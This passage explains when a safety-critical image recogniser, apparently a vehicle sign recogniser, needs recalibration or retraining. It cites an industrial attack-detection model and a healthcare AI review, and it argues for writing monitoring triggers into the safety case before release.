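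Recalibration is enough if the recogniser still separates risky from safe inputs but the error rates have changed. To recalibrate, the team collects new labelled images and recalculates the limit for each leaf. Recalibration can't teach the recogniser what a new sign means.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that detects attacks on an industrial system. Its developers trained it on data from 2015, and by 2017 it was raising three to four false alarms an hour. Recalibrating its threshold made it usable for longer, but its prediction errors kept growing, so the developers concluded that retraining was the most reliable option.

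There is little evidence on when to take each step. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify which result should trigger which action. Support for automated retraining came mostly from simulations and old data. A car maker should therefore write its own triggers into the safety case before release. For example, it could require a fallback within a day if there are 19 errors in a monthly audit of 3,000 clear images.

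Retraining also invalidates the success and failure counts, because they describe the old recogniser. If the team has kept the labelled images and did not train the new recogniser on them, it can run the new recogniser on those images and count again. A log that contains only the outcomes is not enough for this.
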